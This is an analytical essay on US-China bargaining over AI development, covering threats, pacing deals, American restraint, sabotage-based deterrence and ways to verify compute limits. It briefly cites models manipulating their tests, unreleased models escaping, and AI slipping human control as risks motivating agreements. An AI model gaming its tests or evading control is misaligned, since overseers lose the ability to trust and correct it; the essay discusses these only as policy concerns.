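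In the earlier example, racing was worth 3.5 to the leader and 1 to the follower, while a deal that froze the ranking was worth 4.5 and 0.5. The leader could get the follower to sign by giving it a little more than 0.5, or by threatening to take more than 0.5 from it if it kept racing. If the threat works, the leader keeps the whole 4.5.

If the threat fails, the leader has to decide whether to carry it out. If trade restrictions would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.8 through lost business and retaliation, imposing them would leave it with 2.7 instead of the 3.5 it could get by racing without them, so the follower might not believe the threat. The follower would be more likely to believe a threat to restrict AI supplies, since slowing the follower's AI would help the leader. But if those restrictions were worth imposing anyway, the follower would expect them even after it signed. The threat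 works only if the follower believes that the leader will impose the restrictions if it refuses and won't if it signs.

Washington would struggle to establish either belief. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that China retaliated effectively in the 2025 trade war and that Trump backed down. Iran lost its sanctions relief while inspectors were still confirming its compliance.

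McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* gives some reason to think economic pressure could work, since Xi needs foreign trade and investment to keep China's economy growing. But McFaul is comparing American dependence on China with Chinese dependence on the whole world economy, so Washington would need many other countries to join in before it could make full use of that difference.

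Even if a threat succeeded, China would still object to second place. It would sign because refusing had become worse, and in the example it would still value the deal at only 0.5. If it later made its own chips and found other markets, racing would be worth 1 again and it would have a reason to leave the deal.

The country that is behind in AI can also threaten the leader. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), China threatens war because it fears that an American AI system will rapidly improve itself. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, so the resulting agreement applies mostly to American sites. The United States may also have to give China older American models or a share of the economic gains.

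### Smaller deals

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development, without limiting its normal pace. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants them to agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs would include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and an unusual jump in the use of compute. She accepts that verification will never be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that each side would rather comply.

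An agreement to pause only after evidence of danger appears would be easier to sign than an immediate pause, because neither country would have to give up anything until then. The hard part is deciding who must stop. The United States, as the leader, would probably see the warning signs first. Washington would dislike a rule that stopped only the country that saw them, because China could continue until it reached the same point and the American lead disappeared. Beijing would dislike a rule that stopped both countries together, because China would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted.

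The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five smaller steps for talks planned for that September. The governments would set up an "AI red phone", define a "genuine security threat" from AI, form a working group on pacing frontier AI, declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. Neither side would make concessions in exchange.

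The definition would probably be the most useful of the five. In a post before the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between real security threats and "merely technological competition". If the two governments agreed on what counted as a real security threat, Beijing could accept a limit without conceding that its progress in general was a threat.

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing has a selfish reason to talk, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably worries more about a rushed release by an American lab than about Chinese labs, which it believes it can control. The United States might gain by publishing its safety research even if China refused to do the same, since Chinese developers could use the American research to make their models safer.

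Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, proposed a more competitive plan in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The two governments would coordinate against the use of AI as a weapon and against AI that escapes human control. Above this "competition floor", as he calls it, the United States would accelerate as hard as it could and tighten its export controls. As a first step, he wanted one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and an official on each side to work on it.

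Beall says the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it now has some because it controls inputs China needs. However, he would tighten those controls whether or not China cooperated, so Beijing could not win relief by cooperating. His plan would therefore have to rely on the shared fear of runaway AI. It would also leave American developers free to accelerate toward the systems he fears.

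### The danger and the lead

These designs ask for such different things partly because they start from different views of the danger and of the American lead.

| Design | The danger | The American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A 10 percent chance of human extinction is enough to justify a halt | About six months, and worth giving up |
| AI Futures Project | A 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, in a worked example that Gan uses | Six months, in the same example |
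| Goldstein and Salib | Recent escapes by unreleased models are worrying | China is second and will not agree to stay there |
| Wagman | Neither country would benefit from losing control of AI | Washington could sacrifice it by slowing alone |
| Center for American Progress | AI may soon outstrip human control, if it has not already | Better control methods add nothing lasting to it |
| Beall, in Townhall | Two narrow dangers, weapons and runaway AI | A source of leverage that Washington should extend |

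Whether a 10 percent risk justifies a halt depends on how bad the outcome would be. In the earlier worked example, a risk of that size did not stop a state from racing, because losing control of AI was no worse for it than losing the race. If losing control means extinction, valued at −10, racing alone is worth only 2.6 (0.9 × 4 minus 0.1 × 10). That is less than the 3 from shared restraint, so the state does better to hold back as long as the other side does too. A government could therefore accept Scher and colleagues' estimate of the probability but still reject their proposed halt if it expected a bad accident rather than extinction.

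### Would a threat look like containment?

Many people in China already suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold their country back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called Dario Amodei's pacing proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". A threat to throttle China unless it slowed its AI would seem to confirm this suspicion.

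It could also help cause the race it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that Americans have constructed almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. China may not be racing now, but it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI by deepening the dependence that drives those incentives.

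A defender of threats can reply that the suspicion came first and that a politer request from Washington will not remove it. Chinese advisers and lab directors complained to Beall about the export controls and then asked to move from competition to managing risk. This suggests that pressure had not ended their interest in talks, although it is one advocate's account of private meetings. Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

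Schaefer's distinction suggests a way to make a threat less provocative. Washington could first accept the limit for its own companies and let China verify it, then ask China only to do the same. The CCTV post similarly demanded that the United States prove its rules are equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly done so, because American models face more US restrictions than Chinese open-weight models do. This would probably not satisfy Beijing, since the US government has kept its framework for reviewing models secret.

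### Should safety stay separate from trade?

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times) that governments should not trade tariff truces or chip access for promises about cross-border dangers. She wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, partly through informal meetings of experts. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen such meetings since 2023.

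The economics of bargaining support her on some points. Suppose testing its models costs China 1 and prevents accidents that would cost it 2. China would run the tests even if it got nothing in return. If the US offers chips for them, China has a reason to delay the tests and ask for more. A package deal also makes safety work vulnerable to trade disputes. In November 2026, the US government issued a new rule against Chinese use of American chips abroad in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi. If a safety agreement had depended on chip access, the rule could have put it at risk.

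Unlike a test that benefits the country running it, a pause in frontier training could leave one country worse off. An appeal to the shared danger would then not be enough, and the other country would have to offer something from outside AI safety. Tollison and Willett thought linkage could help in this kind of case. It makes sense to keep hotlines, incident reports and safety research out of trade talks, and to consider linkage only for limits that would change the ranking of the two countries.

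Singer's account suggests that linkage got in the way at the 2024 Geneva talks, while Beall's suggests that Washington had too little to link. The talks do not settle the argument, because both accounts fit a meeting at which the Chinese asked for something the Americans would not trade.

### Who would lose more from a slowdown

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual American objection to slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI can amplify a state's power. If that is right, even a small loss of position could matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

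ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese progress, because Chinese labs save effort by following closely behind American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American labs have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

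The effect depends on whether American labs slow development or only delay release. If the US government limited their compute or their use of AI in research, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If the labs kept developing models but held each one back for another six months of tests, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement to regulate its own labs.

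mtslive, in *America First*, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. That seems too strong, since The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, almost matched the leading American ones. Gan's model may seem to confirm ChinaTalk's case, because its follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. But Gan took the 12 months that the follower needs to catch up from the AI Futures Project's example, and the 81 percent follows from that assumption.

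The United States could probably slow down alone for some months while losing only a modest amount, but it would probably need China's agreement for a pause of several years. China would also give up less by signing if most of its progress comes from following the United States, because much of that progress would stop when the Americans did, with or without a treaty.

American politicians may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, and that they should make this lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that the United States needed stricter export controls first. If Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, a longer American lead would make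 China less willing to sign, so waiting for one could make a deal harder to reach.

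## Proposals for American restraint as reassurance

A longer American lead might also frighten China into trying to end it. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Chinese leaders decide that American AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or even go to war. They did not think Beijing believed this yet. They want Washington to make clear that it does not intend to destabilise China's government, which would give Chinese leaders more room to be careful with their own systems.

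In a bargain of this kind, the United States, as the leader in AI, gives up some freedom to use its AI against other states so that its rival has less reason to rush or attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. The paper starts from the fear that AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way in every important respect indefinitely. Such a country could threaten the survival of others, which the paper calls "trampling" them. Nobody knows whether AI can give a country that much power, but a government that expected a rival to get it might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

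The proposed restraint is narrow. The United States would continue developing AI and might even gain the advantage, but would promise not to use it to dominate anyone. The paper does not address the larger concessions of slowing development or maintaining parity with rivals.

### Why China might not believe a sincere promise

A president could make such a promise sincerely and still fail to convince Beijing. China would have to judge how the United States would behave after becoming far more powerful, and American conduct today, while other countries can still punish it, is weak evidence of that. American leaders may also be replaced, or may want more as more becomes possible. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause a war even when both sides have complete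 information, because the side that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight before that happens.

Suppose each country would lose 20 in a war over the American AI programme. Dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and China cannot tell which it faces.

The United States could try to prove its good intentions by spending heavily in advance, which game theorists call a sunk cost. But a restrained government would pay at most 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and later gain 50. An aggressive government would therefore match anything a restrained one would spend, and China would learn nothing from the payment.

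"Tying hands" means accepting a penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word. In the example, a penalty of more than 50 would deter even the aggressive government, so China would no longer need to know which kind of government it faced. A penalty that large is hard to find. Breaking a promise usually damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to a rival, and a country that dominated the world would need other governments' trust much less.

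Deposits that the United States would recover only by keeping its word are more promising, according to the paper, as are "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible. Under such a guarantee, American AI systems could either lack the most threatening abilities or refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Even a model that refused to design weapons might still help build a successor that would design them, or make ordinary scientific discoveries that the military could use.

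Inspection would help China believe an American guarantee. Inspectors would have to confirm that known American systems complied and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States.

### What Washington could offer

*Demonstrating Restraint* lists several measures that the US government could begin soon. None would be enough alone, but the paper suggests that several together might be.

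| Measure | Why China might still have doubts |
|---|---|
| Regular talks about American aims | Talk is cheap, and the aims could change |
| Instructions that tell AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Models do not always follow their instructions |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | They could leave office or change their minds |
| Telling more members of Congress about secret AI weapons | The change could suggest that such weapons are close |
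| Giving Congress a say before a first strike | A president might argue that the law did not apply |
| Chips that block certain dangerous capabilities | They may take several years to develop, and permitted research could still lead to weapons |

The effect of the proposed law on first strikes would depend heavily on its wording. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first, and they can keep some covert operations from all but eight of its members. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so Congress would have to write a law that covered such attacks. Even then, a president who was willing to attack China might ignore the law.

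The paper also describes three more drastic ideas. In one, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Losing them would be a real penalty, but it would matter less as the United States built more data centres at home, and an American government with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force.

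"Active shields" are weapons that can be used only in defence. Each side would have an incentive to propose a test for defensive use that it secretly knew how to fool. A limit based on location would be simpler. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But China would still worry about American weapons without the limit.

The last idea is for American assets to shut down automatically if the United States strikes first. For example, a switch might cut power to military data centres. The Iran deal's snapback rule had a similar structure but left time for diplomacy, whereas a false alarm here could disarm the United States in a crisis. The paper acknowledges that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and that it is far from obvious that Washington should.

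### The hardest setting

Restraint is least convincing when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. According to the paper, even its full list of measures would probably not fully reassure such a rival, but real governments will probably be much less certain, which would make them easier to reassure.

Washington could reassure China more easily if China doubted that the United States would gain the advantage. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States gained the advantage and misused it, and 20 in a war that was certain to stop the American programme. China would do better to attack if it put the chance of the larger loss above 20 percent. If China were sure that the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of misuse was below 20 percent. If China instead saw a 50 percent chance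 that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, the chance of an American advantage would be 25 percent. China would then hold back unless it thought misuse was more than 80 percent likely.

A rival might also expect to catch up eventually. The American promise would then have to last only a few years, which is much more reasonable to ask of a government than a permanent one.

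Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as a danger instead. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she argues that governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got. The example supports her too. If China put the chance of an American advantage at 25 percent and the chance of misuse at 50 percent, the overall danger would be 12.5 percent and China would wait. If an intelligence report then raised the first estimate to 90 percent, the danger would rise to 45 percent and China would attack. Uncertainty can therefore keep the peace for a time, but even an unverified report could end it.

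### Stability through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that stability will come from threats. In its account, no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start one. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

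A state would probably begin with espionage. Its hackers or agents could then quietly corrupt training data, alter a model's weights or make chips fail more often. If this was not enough, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and use missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think that defence is close to hopeless. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, yet hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

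"Superintelligence Strategy" says that the AI powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage, but that this deterrence needs maintenance. It recommends that each government know which actions the other would take, and in what order, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that data centres be far from cities and that the two sides agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

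Governments would also need to see what their rivals were building. Otherwise they might attack a data centre that was only running a chatbot, or miss the project they were worried about. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that can tell a dangerous project from ordinary services.

It is difficult to say exactly what should provoke an attack, because an AI system becomes more capable by degrees, whereas a missile launch is a clear event. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week early, since supremacy would depend on the gap between the two countries and not on a single threshold. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, adds that a government that announces an exact red line tells its rival how close it can safely go.

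Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur could pass off an attack as bad luck. That would help the saboteur avoid retaliation, but a developer who blamed bad luck would try again. An innocent failure could also be mistaken for an attack.

The threat of retaliation may not prevent sabotage either. Suppose the leader's best AI project is worth 10 and the follower's is worth 4. If each destroys the other's, the leader loses 6 more than the follower. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept such an exchange. China could therefore credibly threaten an American project, while an American threat to respond in kind would do less to deter China.

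### Why sabotage puts pressure on both sides to make a deal

If talks fail, both governments can still sabotage each other's AI projects, so they would fall back on MAIM. The threat of sabotage changes the value of refusing an agreement. In the earlier example of unequal states, racing was worth 3.5 to the leader and shared restraint was worth 3, so the follower had to compensate the leader for stopping. If the follower could reduce the value of racing to 2 by sabotaging the leader's project, the leader would accept restraint without compensation.

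Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. A country that wants to build more capable AI would have a reason to accept them, since a rival would be less likely to attack a project it could see was safe. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. An agreement could also set the red lines that are now missing. In his chapter of the collection, Brundage distinguishes between using force against a clear violation of agreed safety standards and attacking out of fear because no standards exist.

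Threats and reassurance can work together. RUSI, a British defence think tank, quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if accompanied by the assurance "And if you stop, I won't". If China expected the United States to sabotage its data centres regardless of what China did, it would have no reason to limit what it built there. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

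A promise not to dominate China would address only one of the fears behind MAIM. Even peaceful American leaders might lose control of their AI, and China might attack the project to prevent that. Washington would therefore have to offer evidence of safety as well as of good intentions. It could run tests, limit risky research or slow development, all of which would also make Americans safer.

### Fearon on the limits of dominance

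In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, James Fearon doubts that AI could let one nuclear-armed country overpower another, because a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. An American lead in AI, however profitable, would not take away the protection China gets from its nuclear weapons.

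The United States could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying China's nuclear forces in one strike or blocking nearly every weapon that survived. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while China used decoys. Missile defences would face similar difficulties, and China could also smuggle a bomb into the United States. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival's AI does not justify panic, extreme measures or a preventive attack.

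If Fearon is right, a promise of restraint would be an excellent concession for the United States to make, because the country would be giving up something it could not do anyway. It would sacrifice as little as it did with the 1922 freeze on its Pacific bases. But China would offer much in return only if it were more afraid than Fearon thinks it should be.

Mueller stresses that wars depend on what leaders believe, and that leaders may believe a decisive advantage is possible even if it isn't. He advises a country leading the AI race not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military. The US government has limited influence over what is said about AI, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

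Fearon's case is also weaker for non-military threats. He expects AI to improve propaganda and to leave societies more distrustful and divided, though he does not think it could make whole populations obey. Even that would threaten a ruling party that fears unrest, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to countering a covert campaign to stir up dissent. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against humans on their own, so his argument does little to reassure a Chinese government that fears an accident with American AI.

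### When China inspects the United States

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a deal that might be made under this kind of pressure. In its scenario, an American company working with the US government has built a system that can do almost all remote work, and no other country has managed to steal it. China threatens war over the project, and the two governments agree that American development will proceed slowly and that China can check that it does. The paper offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction.

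This reverses the order of the Baruch Plan, because the country with the dangerous technology would open up first. That order makes more sense if the purpose is to reassure the weaker side.

Inspection alone might not satisfy China, because a slow American project would still be ahead. The older models or economic benefits the paper mentions would give China a share of the gains while it waited. They could also narrow the gap, which would make a sudden American advantage less likely.

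Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Access to older models on American servers would meet these conditions better than a single transfer of their weights. An annual share of revenue, paid through a third country, would also meet them and would be harder for the Americans to cut off in an unrelated dispute.

The arrangement would probably not stay one-sided for long. As China installed more chips, the United States would want inspectors in China too, because China could otherwise overtake it in secret while it moved slowly. The scenario also starts with a threat of war, and an American government that gave in to one threat might invite others. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises a similar worry, that a country able to make credible commitments gives its rivals a reason to coerce it into making them. The paper recommends that the United States commit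 only to meeting reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

### Exploitation, the next president and secrets

Critics may object that China would exploit American restraint. The objection is weak against a bare promise not to trample anyone, because the United States could still keep its lead, defend itself and go on building, but it is serious against slowing down or sharing technology. Mueller points out that shared technology can strengthen a rival's ability to attack, and that a country cannot make its AI projects both as safe as possible from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Washington could reduce the risk by starting with reversible steps and making each one depend on a Chinese step. It could also get better at identifying who is behind cyberattacks, which would help deter sabotage without threatening China.

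A second objection is that no president can bind the next one, as Iran learned when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Legislation would help somewhat, since a new president would need Congress to repeal it, and chips held abroad would remain there after an election. Neither safeguard would be permanent, but the promise might not have to last very long. Brundage and Werner think China will inevitably develop very powerful AI, even if it stays behind the United States, and China would need the assurance only until then. If that takes three years, an agreement made early in a presidential term could cover most of the period, but if it takes ten, China would have to trust future presidents to keep the agreement.

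The last objection is that reassurance would reveal American secrets. Trump has already refused to open American AI work to China. Some methods would reveal much less than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that security cameras in a data centre are far less intrusive than repeating the centre's calculations to check what it has been doing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could one day inspect a developer's code and report only whether the developer complied, although they call the idea speculative.

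Even a list of data centres would tell China what to attack. The Soviet Union had the same worry in 1946. Supporters of MAIM, however, see this exposure as useful, because a country whose projects are easy to sabotage cannot easily make a secret bid for dominance. An American government would have to weigh the risk of losing a data centre to an attack against the risk of starting a war by hiding one.

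## Whether an AI limit could be checked

Almost every limit on AI described so far requires that one government can catch the other cheating. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks Washington could not catch China. He told Fox News in September 2026 that AI was unlike the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He concluded that a deal would be foolish, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He predicted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused.

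Sacks has a point about the present. Checking now whether China had stopped training stronger AI would be far less reliable than checking missile silos by satellite was under SALT I. But some limits would be much easier to check than others, depending largely on how much computing a violation takes and how much each government lets the other see.

### The inspection dilemma

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. Inspectors must learn enough to be sure a state is keeping its promise, but if they learn too much, their government could use the information to attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

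Suppose China would trust an American pause only if it could inspect at least 60 percent of American AI sites, but the United States would feel exposed if China inspected more than 40 percent. No level of inspection would satisfy both. If a better method gave China the same confidence from inspecting 30 percent, any level between 30 and 40 percent would satisfy both.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) explains why the dilemma is worse for some technologies. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, a close look will reveal a lot about other things. Cooperation is hardest when both are true. A missile silo has one obvious purpose and stands by itself. AI looks like one of the hardest cases, because the same chip can train a translation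 program or a system that breaks into computers, and the data centre around it may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), points out that a list of data centres is less sensitive than a record of what the chips inside have computed, which would contain a developer's models and methods. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack.

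### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The cover was convincing because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only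 in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent several years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing both that it would fail to catch cheats and that it would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. These objections are the two sides of the inspection dilemma. The convention still has no inspectors.

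Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention did limited damage to the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them. A country that kept to an unverified AI pause while its rival cheated would fall behind in a technology it badly wanted.

Inspection is sometimes possible even when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and the host may protect some secrets during a visit. But AI inspectors have no test as simple as checking a chemical sample for a banned substance.

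### How much computing a violation takes

One advantage for AI inspectors is that a forbidden training run needs many chips or a lot of time. An H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest limit proposed for a treaty, while 10,000 chips would need about three days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible a site would be at different sizes. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the same arithmetic.

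| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling units like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Large cooling equipment beside a fairly small building |

Large sites matter most, because one site with 10,000 chips has as much computing power as 625 hidden groups of 16. But if the limit were 10²⁴ training operations, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably not detect the site. At a limit of 10²⁶, the same site would need about eight years. A looser limit is therefore much easier to check, although it allows more powerful models. The four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

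### Finding the chips

Inspectors could track chips from the factory or look for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on the chips, because secret data centres may be hard to find and many small ones can be used together.

Supply records would show who had bought enough chips to break a limit. Very few companies would have to keep these records. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten point to the only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips. Smugglers could evade the records by sending chips through third countries. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious routes, but a full registry of chips is only a proposal.

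TSMC's records would also omit the chips China makes for itself. The system Koopmanschap and Barten assess would halt production at any factory inspectors could not track, so it would require China to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, which is the main subject of Sacks's objection.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server would send it a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and expects that engineers could soon add the software to chips. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret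 key could put it in another device and make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

Satellites can already find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could also help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. However, cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power and could be mistaken for data centres, and the US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone.

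A state could hide a site underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and it could falsify its utilities' records. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks. They add that hiding a site would probably involve more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

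### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could visit to count them, install cameras that show whether anyone has moved one, and look for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Visits require permission but no new technology. However, inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

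Inspectors might get around this by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient at training a large model together. According to the paper, this would require only small changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful, because newer training methods need much less communication between chips.

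Security features inside the chips could reveal more. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Several companies already sell chips with these features, but they designed them mainly to protect cloud customers. A treaty would have to assume that a chip's owner might attack the chip. Baker and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. China and the United States would also worry about flaws hidden in each other's chips.

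Ansari argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips. A weakness inserted at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run. Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop suitable chips, and another four years to put enough of them into use. On that schedule, a government could not rely on them for five and a half to eight years.

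Inspectors could also rerun parts of the developer's training. The developer would save copies of its model at regular points in training, along with the data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would choose some of the segments between copies at random, rerun them and check whether the results nearly matched the saved copies. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the segments and inspectors reran 50, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

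This would catch a false account of declared work, but not work the developer never declared. To find that, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done, perhaps by measuring their power use. If errors in that comparison left 5 percent of the work done by 10,000 chips unexplained, a developer could hide about 5 × 10²³ operations a month. It could reach 10²⁴ operations in two months, but would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶.

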